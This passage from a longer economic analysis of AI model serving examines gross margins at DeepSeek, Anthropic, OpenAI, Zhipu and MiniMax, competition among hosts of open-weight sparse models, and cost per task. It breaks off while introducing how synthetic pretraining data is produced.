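DeepSeek then cut its prices. In September 2025 it charged $0.28 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.028 for cached input and $0.42 for output. At those prices, the traffic of that day in early 2025 would have brought in about $155,000, for a margin of 44% on the same GPU bill. The actual margin was probably higher, because DeepSeek had since made attention cheaper to run. According to LMSYS, DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, stores its experts in a four-bit format, which takes half the memory per parameter of DeepSeek-V3's eight-bit format. The 84.5% margin therefore describes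 one day's traffic at prices DeepSeek no longer charges, on hardware and software it has since improved.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. It amended the filing a week later to add third-quarter figures. The accounts cover a far larger business than DeepSeek's and report actual revenue.

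Gross margin depends on what the company classes as the cost of serving. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cost of revenue for tokens served to customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. Revenue was $16.29 billion, so the gross margin was about 85%, the same figure given in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo). The growth rate implies a cost of about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion, and so a gross margin of about 12%.

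Anthropic spent much more on other computing than on serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the half-year total at $8.945 billion. If the $2.4 billion is all computing, about 27% of the total went to serving customers and the other $6.5 billion went mainly to research and training. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research and development, which cannot be right if the total was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the entire research budget, including salaries.

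The gross margin depends heavily on how a company divides its computing costs between serving and research. The division is a matter of judgment, because the same GPUs can answer customers in the afternoon and train models at night. Each $1 billion moved from research to serving would lower Anthropic's half-year gross margin by about six percentage points. If Anthropic counted all its computing as a cost of serving, the margin would be 45%. That figure is a useful lower limit, but it doesn't reflect what it costs to answer one more request.

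The table shows how total computing costs and operating results changed. The adjusted margin excludes employees' share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55 cents | –$693 million | 10% |
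| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 48 cents | +$974 million | 19% |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58 cents | –$567 million | 15% |

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This ratio fell a lot afterwards, but stopped falling in the third quarter of 2026, when computing costs grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that the second quarter was the only one of the past seven with an operating profit.

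Anthropic's amended filing gives two main reasons for the third-quarter loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

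Anthropic does not state how much more the short-term capacity cost. A premium of about 50% would be enough to explain the whole rise from 48 to 58 cents. Such a premium would raise H in the margin formula and is unrelated to how the models work.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, but higher use more than made up for it.

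The total of $9.86 billion includes research, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin for the third quarter. Sacra makes the same point about Anthropic's measure, "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by all computing costs and fell from 2.08 to 1.72. If serving took the same 27% of computing as in the first half, the gross margin was still about 84%. If Anthropic used all of the short-term capacity for customers, the margin was at most 70.5%. The lower figure is plausible, because the company says it buys short-term capacity when demand is high.

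Future margins depend heavily on u. Anthropic has signed long contracts for computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that about 70% of the value of seven listed deals was non-cancellable. Most customers, however, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore accepts a lower P for a steadier u by offering token discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

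*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026. To keep computing costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that year, up from an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter. This estimate is rough because payments and accounting expenses can fall in different years. If revenue falls short, the extra GPUs will be partly idle and the margin will fall, however efficient the models are.

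### OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI's reported accounts show much larger losses but less about the cost of serving. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Payments to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its investors, made up about 81% of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs. These shares do not give the cost of revenue itself, so they do not give a gross margin.

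Net losses are even less informative. OpenAI's was $60.4 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's was $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In both cases, most of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss came from securities that investors can convert into shares. When the company's valuation rises, these securities become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no money.

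The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax published gross margins in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Zhipu reported about 50% for the first half of 2025, but most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, and its cloud service had a gross margin of about zero. MiniMax reported about 23% for the first nine months of 2025, up from 12% in 2024. Most of its revenue came from consumer apps, which had much lower margins than its sales of model access to developers. MiniMax's language models are sparse, so a sparse design does not guarantee a margin like Anthropic's.

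Comparing such figures is harder when companies sell through partners. Anthropic sells directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a platform, which keeps $20, and serving costs $15. The developer is left with $65 in every case, but it can report three different gross margins:

| Treatment of the sale | Reported revenue | Gross margin |
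|---|---|---|
| Full price as revenue, platform's fee as cost of revenue | $100 | 65% |
| Full price as revenue, platform's fee as a selling expense | $100 | 85% |
| Only the developer's share as revenue | $80 | 81% |

Anyone who compares two developers' margins therefore has to check how each accounts for partners' fees, free users and shared GPUs. A difference of ten or twenty percentage points may come entirely from those accounting choices.

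### Estimates of 80% and 90%

Some commentators estimate from list prices that developers keep 90% or more of what customers pay for a token. For example, if a million output tokens from Opus 5.5 sell for $20 and cost $2 to serve, the margin is 90%. The $2 figure is uncertain because Anthropic publishes neither the model's size nor its speed on a given chip. Estimates for DeepSeek-R1, used as a stand-in, range from 20 cents to $2.96 per million output tokens, which would give margins from 85% to 99% at the same $20 price.

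The accounts are a better test. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15% of its revenue. If discounts and subscriptions meant that customers paid on average a third less than list price, the cost was about 10% of list price. A 90% margin at list prices is therefore compatible with the 85% margin in the accounts. With the same discount, the 12% margin of early 2025 corresponds to about 41% at list prices, so 90% would have been far too high then.

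Estimates from before the filing varied widely. PitchBook (2026), a provider of financial data, inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter of 2026 from computing costs. According to the filing, the margin would have been 52% even if all computing had counted as a serving cost. An outside estimate, reconstructed by the economist Brad DeLong, had Anthropic's margin on inference rising from about 38% to over 70% within a year. The margin did rise, but the estimate is too low for the first half of 2026 if the company's classification of costs is fair.

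Sceptics expected the opposite. In May 2026, Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* argued that Anthropic's costs grow in line with its revenue and that its first quarterly profit depended on temporarily cheap computing. It cited a report that inference had cost 23% more than the company forecast. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* also reports that margins at both companies fell short of plan.

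The claim about costs does not fit the first half of 2026, when revenue rose about fourteenfold and the cost of revenue rose 2.35 times. Reallocating some research costs would not close a gap of that size. The concern about cheap computing has more support, because the company returned to an operating loss the next quarter, when it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. A company can earn a high margin on each token and still have a fragile overall profit.

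### What sparsity contributes

Anthropic's serving cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later, a sixfold drop. In the margin formula, this means P × T × u ÷ H rose sixfold. Doubling the share of capacity sold from 45% to 90%, while newer chips and software tripled output per dollar, would explain the entire change with no change in the models' design. Many other combinations would too, including some in which customers moved to higher-priced models.

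Software alone can produce larger changes than that. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers made DeepSeek-V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release. This is an extreme case because the first version barely worked. But the model's number of experts and active fraction did not change, so sparsity explains none of the gain.

DeepSeek's architecture is public, so its disclosure allows a rough estimate of batch size. Each decode server produced 14,800 tokens per second and each user received 20 to 22, so a server was handling about 700 requests at once, and a group of 18 servers about 12,700. That is above the critical batch of 9,600 calculated earlier, in the range where sparse models have their greatest advantage.

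If serving cost had scaled with arithmetic, a dense model of equal quality would have cost four times as much to serve at q = 4. The day's bill would have been about $348,000 and the theoretical margin 38% instead of 84.5%, so sparsity would account for up to 46 percentage points of the margin. Its true contribution was smaller, because a sparse design does not reduce the time GPUs spend reading the KV cache, and it adds communication between them.

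For a host with only a few hundred requests in progress, the contribution could be zero or negative. Sparse models need many more users than dense models to reach the same economies of scale, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also notes, so sparsity and utilisation are hard to separate even in principle.

The estimate also holds the price fixed at R1's level. DeepSeek could set that price partly because its costs were low, and a developer with a dense model might have charged more. We can't do even this kind of calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI without knowing whether their models are sparse and, if so, how sparse.

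### Dearer memory

Memory chips became scarce and more expensive in 2026, as AI data centres took up more of the supply. This matters particularly for sparse models. At q = 4, DeepSeek-V3's parameters need about 4.5 times as much memory as those of a dense model of equal quality.

Higher memory prices reduce the margin by raising H, the cost of a GPU-hour. Suppose memory accounts for a quarter of the $2 cost of a GPU-hour, and memory prices double. The GPU-hour then costs $2.50. The margin of the busy cluster in the first table falls from 69% to 61%, and that of the half-idle cluster from 44% to 31%. Providers that bought their GPUs or signed long leases before the increase are protected for a while, but a host entering the market now must pay the higher price.

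Higher memory prices also affect small hosts more. DeepSeek-V3's experts fill about half the memory of 16 H100s, but only about 6% of the memory of 144. For a large provider, the increase therefore mainly raises the cost of storing long conversations, which dense models also have to store.

Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but at four bits each they would need about 800 gigabytes, only a fifth more than DeepSeek-V3 at eight bits. LMSYS's software for V4 can also move part of the KV cache from the GPU to the server's ordinary memory. That leaves room for larger batches, although ordinary memory has become more expensive too. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would still need 1.4 terabytes at four bits, which would fill more than 17 H100s, not counting the KV cache.

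## How open-weight sparse models push prices towards cost

Any company with enough GPUs can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the model's price towards what an efficient host pays to serve it. That price also limits what closed developers can charge for routine work. For hard tasks, many customers still pay several times as much per token for the best closed models.

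### Competition between hosts of the same model

All hosts of an open-weight model sell much the same thing, and a customer can switch between them in minutes. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, describes how to switch to GLM 5.2, a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. A programmer who uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, enters another host's web address, an account key and the model's name. The tool then sends its requests to GLM 5.2 instead of Claude.

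When moving is this easy, a host that charges slightly less than its rivals can take their customers, so the rivals have to respond. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) analyses the outcome of this competition on a platform where hosts bid for requests. The platform sends nearly all requests to the qualified host with the lowest cost, and that host's margin approaches the difference between its own cost and the second-lowest. If the lowest cost is 5 cents per million tokens and the second-lowest is 8, the price settles near 8 cents and the cheapest host keeps about 3. A large expert-parallel cluster is therefore profitable for its owner only until a second host builds one.

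### How many hosts can survive

Hosts also have fixed costs, which limit how many of them a market can support. Suppose each host pays 4.9 cents per million tokens for GPUs, as in the May 2026 benchmark, and $8,200 a day for ten engineers. The number of equal-sized hosts that can cover their costs is

number of hosts = (price − GPU cost) × tokens sold per day ÷ fixed cost per day

| Price per million tokens | Hosts, if customers want 100 billion tokens a day | Hosts, if customers want 1 trillion |
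|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.10 | 0 | 6 |
| $0.15 | 1 | 12 |
| $0.25 | 2 | 24 |

With a trillion tokens a day and a price of 25 cents, 24 hosts can break even. If one cuts its price to 10 cents and the others follow, only six can. But if those six offer the same service, each still gains by undercutting the others, until the price reaches 4.9 cents and none can pay its engineers. The market can last only if faster answers, better reliability, a contract or something similar stops customers from leaving over a fraction of a cent. More hosts can also survive if they spread their engineers' salaries over several models.

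The model's developer must also recover the cost of training and research. Suppose it spends $100 million on these, gives away the parameters and becomes one of the six hosts charging 10 cents. Together the six sell 365 trillion tokens a year and earn $18.6 million more than they pay for GPUs. The developer's share is $3.1 million, of which $3 million goes to its engineers. Even if it served every customer at that price, it would need more than six years to recover the $100 million, and the model would be out of date long before then. A closed developer that sold all 365 trillion tokens at $1 would earn $347 million above its GPU costs in one year.

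An open-weight developer can improve on this by selling access before it publishes the parameters, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, or by selling subscriptions, as Zhipu does for coding. Some developers don't need to earn the money back from tokens. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that it was planning to publish the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

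### What hosts charge in practice

Prices for the same open-weight model differ more than this theory suggests. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked the routing service OpenRouter, where the number of hosts grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and fourteen open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. Hosts of the same model often charged very different prices, and in extreme cases the standard deviation was 1.7 times the average price. Hosts still seemed to be competing actively, since they changed the prices of open-weight models in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

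*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Chinese routing service AI Ping, found much less variation in price. It reports that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's own price in the last quarter of 2025. Speed, maximum text length and error handling varied far more. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that runs AI Ping, but this finding does not obviously favour the company.

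Neither pattern shows that hosts price at their own cost. In China, hosts seem to copy the developer's price list. On OpenRouter, some customers pay more for the same model weights, partly to get faster service. On AI Ping, 77% of default routing settings put performance ahead of price.

Cutting prices also wins less business than the theory predicts. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day and found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. By that estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. If serving costs were half the old price, its profit would fall by a tenth. OpenRouter's routing rules account for part of the response. The estimate covers only short-run changes, so customers may react more strongly to a price difference that lasts for months.

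### Spare capacity and scarce chips

Hosts can easily install more capacity for one model than customers on a routing service use. According to a 2025 estimate, a single rack could serve OpenRouter's entire demand for output from DeepSeek V3.1 about 20 times over. At the speeds in the May 2026 benchmark, a 72-GPU rack produces about 39 billion output tokens a day. A twentieth of that would be about 2 billion, or about 15% of what one host needs to run efficiently. In 2025, Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts of DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter (*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). If they had shared 2 billion tokens a day equally, each would have had about 1% of what it needed to run efficiently.

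Hosts can also have customers outside OpenRouter, though, and Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all language-model use. If demand for DeepSeek elsewhere was in proportion, serving everyone would have taken about five racks. DeepSeek's own service was already producing 168 billion output tokens a day in early 2025, enough to occupy more than four such racks, which supports a figure of that order.

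Even five racks may be too few, because the estimate leaves out daily peaks and the work of reading long prompts. Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, read far more than they write. Hosts can also load other models onto GPUs that DeepSeek's customers don't need, so the estimate shows that one model can have too many hosts, but not that the industry has too many GPUs.

If GPUs are scarce overall, hosts have less reason to undercut one another, because they could not serve the extra customers. Suppose customers would buy a trillion tokens a day if the price equalled cost, but hosts can supply only 600 billion. If demand falls by 1.1% for every 1% increase in price, the price has to rise by about 60% to bring demand down to supply. Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond less to price than demand for one host does. If so, the price would have to rise further.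 Hosts that rent GPUs from others may not benefit from the higher price, because the owners can raise the rent.

Open weights don't guarantee that prices keep falling. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calls this the first increase in list prices for an open model and puts it at 2.3 to 4.6 times for output tokens. Scarce GPUs may have been the reason, but DeepSeek may also have set the earlier prices low to attract customers.

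Commentators disagree about how long the shortage of computing power will last. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end it. They cite SemiAnalysis for the opposite view, that the shortage will let the leading developers keep high gross margins. SemiAnalysis's argument matters more for prices in 2027, but Narayanan and Kapur can still be right about the long run if the shortage lasts only a few years.

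### How an open model limits a closed model's price

An open-weight model can force a closed developer to cut prices without taking any of its customers. Suppose customers would pay up to $5 to have a task done, and the closed model costs 50 cents per task to serve. A host then offers an open-weight model that does the task for $1. For 80 of every 100 tasks, customers value the closed model's answer at only 20 cents more than the open model's, so they will pay at most $1.20 for it. The other 20 tasks are hard, and customers will still pay up to $5 for the closed model to do them.

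| What the closed developer sells | Gross profit per 100 tasks | Open model's share of tasks | Open model's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at $5, no open rival | $450 | 0% | 0% |
| One model at $5 | $90 | 80% | 44% |
| One model at $1.20 | $70 | 0% | 0% |
| Its best model at $5 and a cheaper one at $1.20 | $146 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the developer keeps every customer but still loses two-thirds of its gross profit, so an open model's market share can be a poor measure of its effect on prices. The developer does best with two models, as long as the cheaper one can't do the hard tasks.

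OpenAI's price cuts on 30 July 2026 fit this pattern, as they were deepest where customers had the most cheap alternatives. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, fell by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the mid-range Terra fell by 20%, to $2 and $12, and the price of the top model, Sol, did not change.

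OpenAI attributes the price cuts to efficiency. New low-level code reduced the cost of serving by 20%, and other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together these would lower costs by about 30%, much less than the 80% price cut. If Luna had cost 20 cents to serve per dollar of revenue before the cut, the same usage would now cost 14 cents and bring in 20 cents, and the gross margin would fall from 80% to 30%. OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not quantify, so the actual margin is unknown.

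The timing also points to competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI cut prices only three weeks after launching the models, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links the cuts to customers moving to Chinese models. But the two companies compete with each other too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its top model, Fable 5, and might have done so without any open-weight rivals.

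Competition between resellers rarely makes closed models cheaper. When OpenAI cut its prices, Amazon's cloud service matched the cuts for the same models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Demirer and colleagues likewise found that sellers of the same closed model charged almost the same price.

Longer-run prices show the same split between cheap and expensive models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Prices of the top models show no clear trend.

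### Price per token and cost per task

Some open-weight models looked very cheap per token in the summer of 2026. Alderson put GLM 5.2 at about $4.40 per million tokens in early July, about 18% of the $25 Anthropic charged for Opus output and 15% of the price of GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, at $3 for input and $15 for output, cost 30% as much as Fable 5, by Mozilla's comparison. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) provides the best evidence for DeepSeek V4. On AI Gateway, Vercel's routing service, the average token from the small V4-Flash cost a sixteenth of the overall average in July. Even if its whole price had risen 4.6-fold in August, it would have cost less than a third of that average.

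Open-weight models are not always the cheapest. Kimi K3 costs 15 times as much as Luna for input and 12.5 times as much for output. Vercel found that customers paid over eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 as for DeepSeek's models.

Customers pay to get a task done, and models differ in how many tokens and attempts they need. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) suggests this measure:

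cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts

According to Alderson, GLM 5.2 uses more tokens per task than Opus because it reasons at greater length. At 18% of the price per token, it would cost as much as Opus if it used 5.7 times as many tokens. Alderson expects it to be more than 50% cheaper for nearly all work, which requires it to use less than 2.8 times as many tokens.

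On hard tasks, a model with cheaper tokens can cost more overall. Say one attempt costs $2 with Opus and 70 cents with GLM 5.2, which uses twice as many tokens. Opus succeeds 90% of the time and GLM 5.2 60% of the time, so they need 1.11 and 1.67 attempts on average. The computing then costs $2.22 per completed task with Opus and $1.17 with GLM 5.2. But if a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the total rises to $7.78 with Opus and $9.50 with GLM 5.2. This is one reason customers pay for the best model even if its tokens seem overpriced.

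The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, treats the price cuts as a sign that models have become commodities. Test results in an earlier post by Tunguz show that token prices can mislead. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on a set of standard tests, but GPT-5.5 cost 28% less to run, even though its price per token was higher.

In another case that Tunguz reports, the legal software company Harvey compared Opus with an older Kimi model on 100 legal tasks. Harvey gave the Kimi model extra training on its own data, which it could do only because Moonshot publishes the model's parameters. Kimi's completion rate rose from 11% to 15%, compared with 14% for Opus. The test cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus, or about $6 and $68 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of the extra training, and both models failed at least 85% of the tasks,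 so a law firm would need to check every answer.

The cost of a task also depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which eight leading models worked on 500 programming tasks. They read over 150 tokens for each one they wrote, and their token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. If input costs a fifth as much as output, output makes up only about 3% of the bill. If all the input is cached at a 90% discount, that share rises to about a quarter. Output prices of $4.40 and $25 are therefore a poor guide to what a coding agent will cost.

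### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

Open-weight models have gained a much larger share of tokens than of spending. The figures below come from OpenRouter for 2025 and from Vercel's gateway for 2026. The last one comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
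|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| December 2025 | 25% | not given | Demirer and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| 22 August 2026 | 62% | not given | Constellation Research |

The rise has not been steady. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share reached 45% in August 2025, then fell to 25% as customers moved to a new closed model from xAI. The August 2026 figure is for a single record day, six days after DeepSeek's price increase. The increase evidently had not driven customers away by then.

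Anthropic's position on Vercel's gateway resembles the second row of the pricing example above. In July 2026, it received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens, and its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as everyone else's. Vercel points out that Anthropic has no very cheap model, so its customers have to go elsewhere to save money on simple tasks. OpenAI's customers could switch to GPT-5-Nano, which accounted for 85% of OpenAI's token growth that month.

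Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures don't reflect discounts from other hosts. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, and open-weight models seem much less common among businesses in general. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which uses payments by American companies that manage their spending through Ramp, reports that only 6.4% of the companies that paid for AI in August 2026 used a routing service. Ramp treats this share as an upper limit for the use of open models.

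Even so, the average price these companies paid fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. Ramp attributes the fall mainly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to growing use of their cheaper models. The share of tokens from the most advanced models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. That was still higher than at the start of July, although commentators have cited the drop as evidence of commoditisation.

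The average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept using June's mix of models. An average can therefore fall without any model becoming cheaper. When customers move simple work to a smaller model, they save money and the developer may lose revenue, but the move doesn't lower the margin on any token. Luna's 80% price cut is better evidence of pressure on margins because it applied to the same model.

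The evidence on demand for the most expensive models is mixed. *Cracks in the AI thesis*, an earlier letter by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, argues that weak sales of Fable 5 show a limit to what businesses will pay for better performance. On Vercel's gateway, however, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending in July, second to Opus 4.8.

### Switching costs and the move into applications

Changing the API address takes minutes, but a business also has to check whether the new model works for it. Alderson found GLM 5.2 slower than Opus but could hardly tell them apart otherwise, except that GLM 5.2 couldn't take images and its web search was poor. Tools built for Claude also need a host that supports Anthropic's request format. In late 2025, Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, for a given model, an average of 3.6 supported this format and 12.2 supported OpenAI's.

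Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers suggests that quality is not the main obstacle to using open models. Only 17% said that performance was not good enough, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% security, privacy or compliance. Businesses could avoid some of these problems by paying a host instead of running a model themselves.

Studies differ on how much customers switch models. In mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud service relied on a single model, and that most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers on OpenRouter moved to it from Claude 3.5, and hardly anyone left OpenAI or Google. A year later, three-quarters of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their model mix in a single month. The difference may reflect who uses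 each service as well as a change in behaviour.

Customers who stay with closed models can lose a lot of money. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. Moving this use to the open models would have lowered the average price by over 70%. They extrapolate this to savings of $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. The estimate assumes that test scores measure everything customers care about in a model. Customers probably pay some of the difference for reliability, security or support, or to avoid the cost of switching.

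Developers can also create new switching costs by selling applications instead of tokens. Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition will push the price of tokens towards marginal cost, because several companies offer similar models that customers can easily compare. They expect developers to avoid this by selling products that hold a company's documents, instructions and working history. A customer could replace the model inside such a product in minutes, but might need months to move everything else. They suggest an AI "digital worker" that knows how every team in a company works could be harder to replace than ordinary business software.

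This could protect profits even if tokens become a commodity. But Microsoft and Google already sell office software to most large companies and can add AI to existing contracts. Customers may also insist on being able to take their data with them. Some developers are hedging by also selling rivals' models. According to Tunguz, OpenAI has partnered with the host Baseten to resell open-weight models, which lets OpenAI earn something from customers who don't choose OpenAI's own models.

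Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that, at a net margin of 5%, developers would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years. This revenue estimate is too high because companies normally calculate net profit after deducting depreciation, which already spreads the cost of the investment over its lifetime. Their main argument depends on whether customers will come to see the leading models as interchangeable, not on this estimate. Anthropic's 65% share of spending shows that many of Vercel's customers did not see them that way in July 2026.

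### Separating sparsity from open weights

Open weights create competition between hosts whether or not the model is sparse. In Li and colleagues' data, sending requests for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, to cheaper hosts instead of to its developer cut the bill by 37.8%.

Sparsity changes how low the price can go and which hosts can match that price. The next table applies the earlier cost formulas for H100s to DeepSeek-V3 and to a dense model of equal quality, assuming q = 4. The costs are per million output tokens and exclude the KV cache and communication.

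| Requests in progress | Sparse model (671 billion parameters) | Dense model (148 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | $1.54 | $0.39 |
| 4,096 | $0.03 | $0.08 |

If both models are open-weight, large hosts can sell the sparse one for less, and customers benefit. A small host does better with the dense one, because its serving costs are about five times those of a large host for the dense model and more than 50 times for the sparse one. In the 2026 benchmarks, where small hosts used fewer and newer GPUs, the gap for sparse models was at most about threefold. Open weights let more hosts into the market, but even with this smaller gap, sparsity favours the large ones.

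A closed developer with a sparse model keeps these savings only until a competitor offers something similar. Open weights speed this up by giving every large host the same low costs at once.

Price data cannot yet show how much each factor contributes. Demirer and colleagues find that open models are 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. But many open models are sparse, and companies hosting them have no training costs to recover, which could each explain part of the gap. Closed developers rarely say whether their models are sparse, so the effect of sparsity is hard to isolate. A model's size also doesn't predict its price well. Li and colleagues found that models with similar numbers of active parameters sold at quite different prices.

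Sparsity may also increase competition indirectly, by making it cheaper to train a model and give it away. Du estimates that American developers spend 63 times as much on training as Chinese ones, and attributes the gap to differences in architecture because the cost per unit of computation did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence for the effect of sparsity, since developers also differ in how much computation they choose to use and in what they count as training. But if sparse designs let even a few more developers publish strong models, closed developers will face more competition, some of it from developers whose training costs are low enough that they don't need to charge high prices.

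## How synthetic pretraining works and what it costs

In synthetic pretraining, generated or rewritten text makes up much of the training data from early on. This has let models of up to 8 billion parameters reach a given test score with far fewer training tokens. The text is cheap to produce. A small model can rewrite a trillion tokens for less than $100,000. If a large model writes them and the developer discards nine tokens in ten, the cost is about $6 million. Finding out which text improves the model can cost more than producing the text.

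*It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias, uses "synthetic pretraining" more narrowly, to mean training only on synthetic text. Most developers mix synthetic text with human-written text.

### From source text to training text

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. The developer chooses source texts, such as encyclopedia articles or filtered web pages.
2. A model rewrites each text or generates something new from it.
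3. Filters remove duplicates, broken outputs and, where possible, wrong answers.
4. The developer mixes the remaining text with human text.
5. It trains a small model on the mixture and measures the result on standard tests.
6. It revises the sources, instructions or proportions and tries again, before paying for the full corpus.

The second step can produce very different kinds of text. The simplest method is rephrasing. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity output in 2019. The rephrased version changes the wording but keeps the year, the amount and the share of solar power. The rewriter needs no prior knowledge of California because the source contains all the facts.

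A developer can also generate problems whose answers a program can check. Pleias started from about 3,000 mathematical exercises, changed the numbers at random and had software recompute each solution. A program can check computer code by running it. Because answers can be checked, a model that solves a hard problem only once in ten attempts can still supply correct solutions if the developer discards the nine failures. Tramel cites a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and a trillion training tokens. Making a fifth of those tokens reasoning data raised the model's score on coding tests from 41% to 50%. The gap widened after later training, when the version given the reasoning data earlier scored 32% on one programming benchmark and the other version scored 13%.

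The most ambitious method is to simulate agents at work. A model might receive a copy of a software project with a bug, read the files, run commands and correct its own mistakes, while the developer records every step. The web contains few such records because people rarely write down these steps. There is little public evidence on how well the records work in pretraining. In February 2026, Tramel listed only one published method of this kind.

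### One article's route through the pipeline

Pleias built its public dataset, SYNTH, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Suppose one source is a passage on the construction of the Suez Canal.

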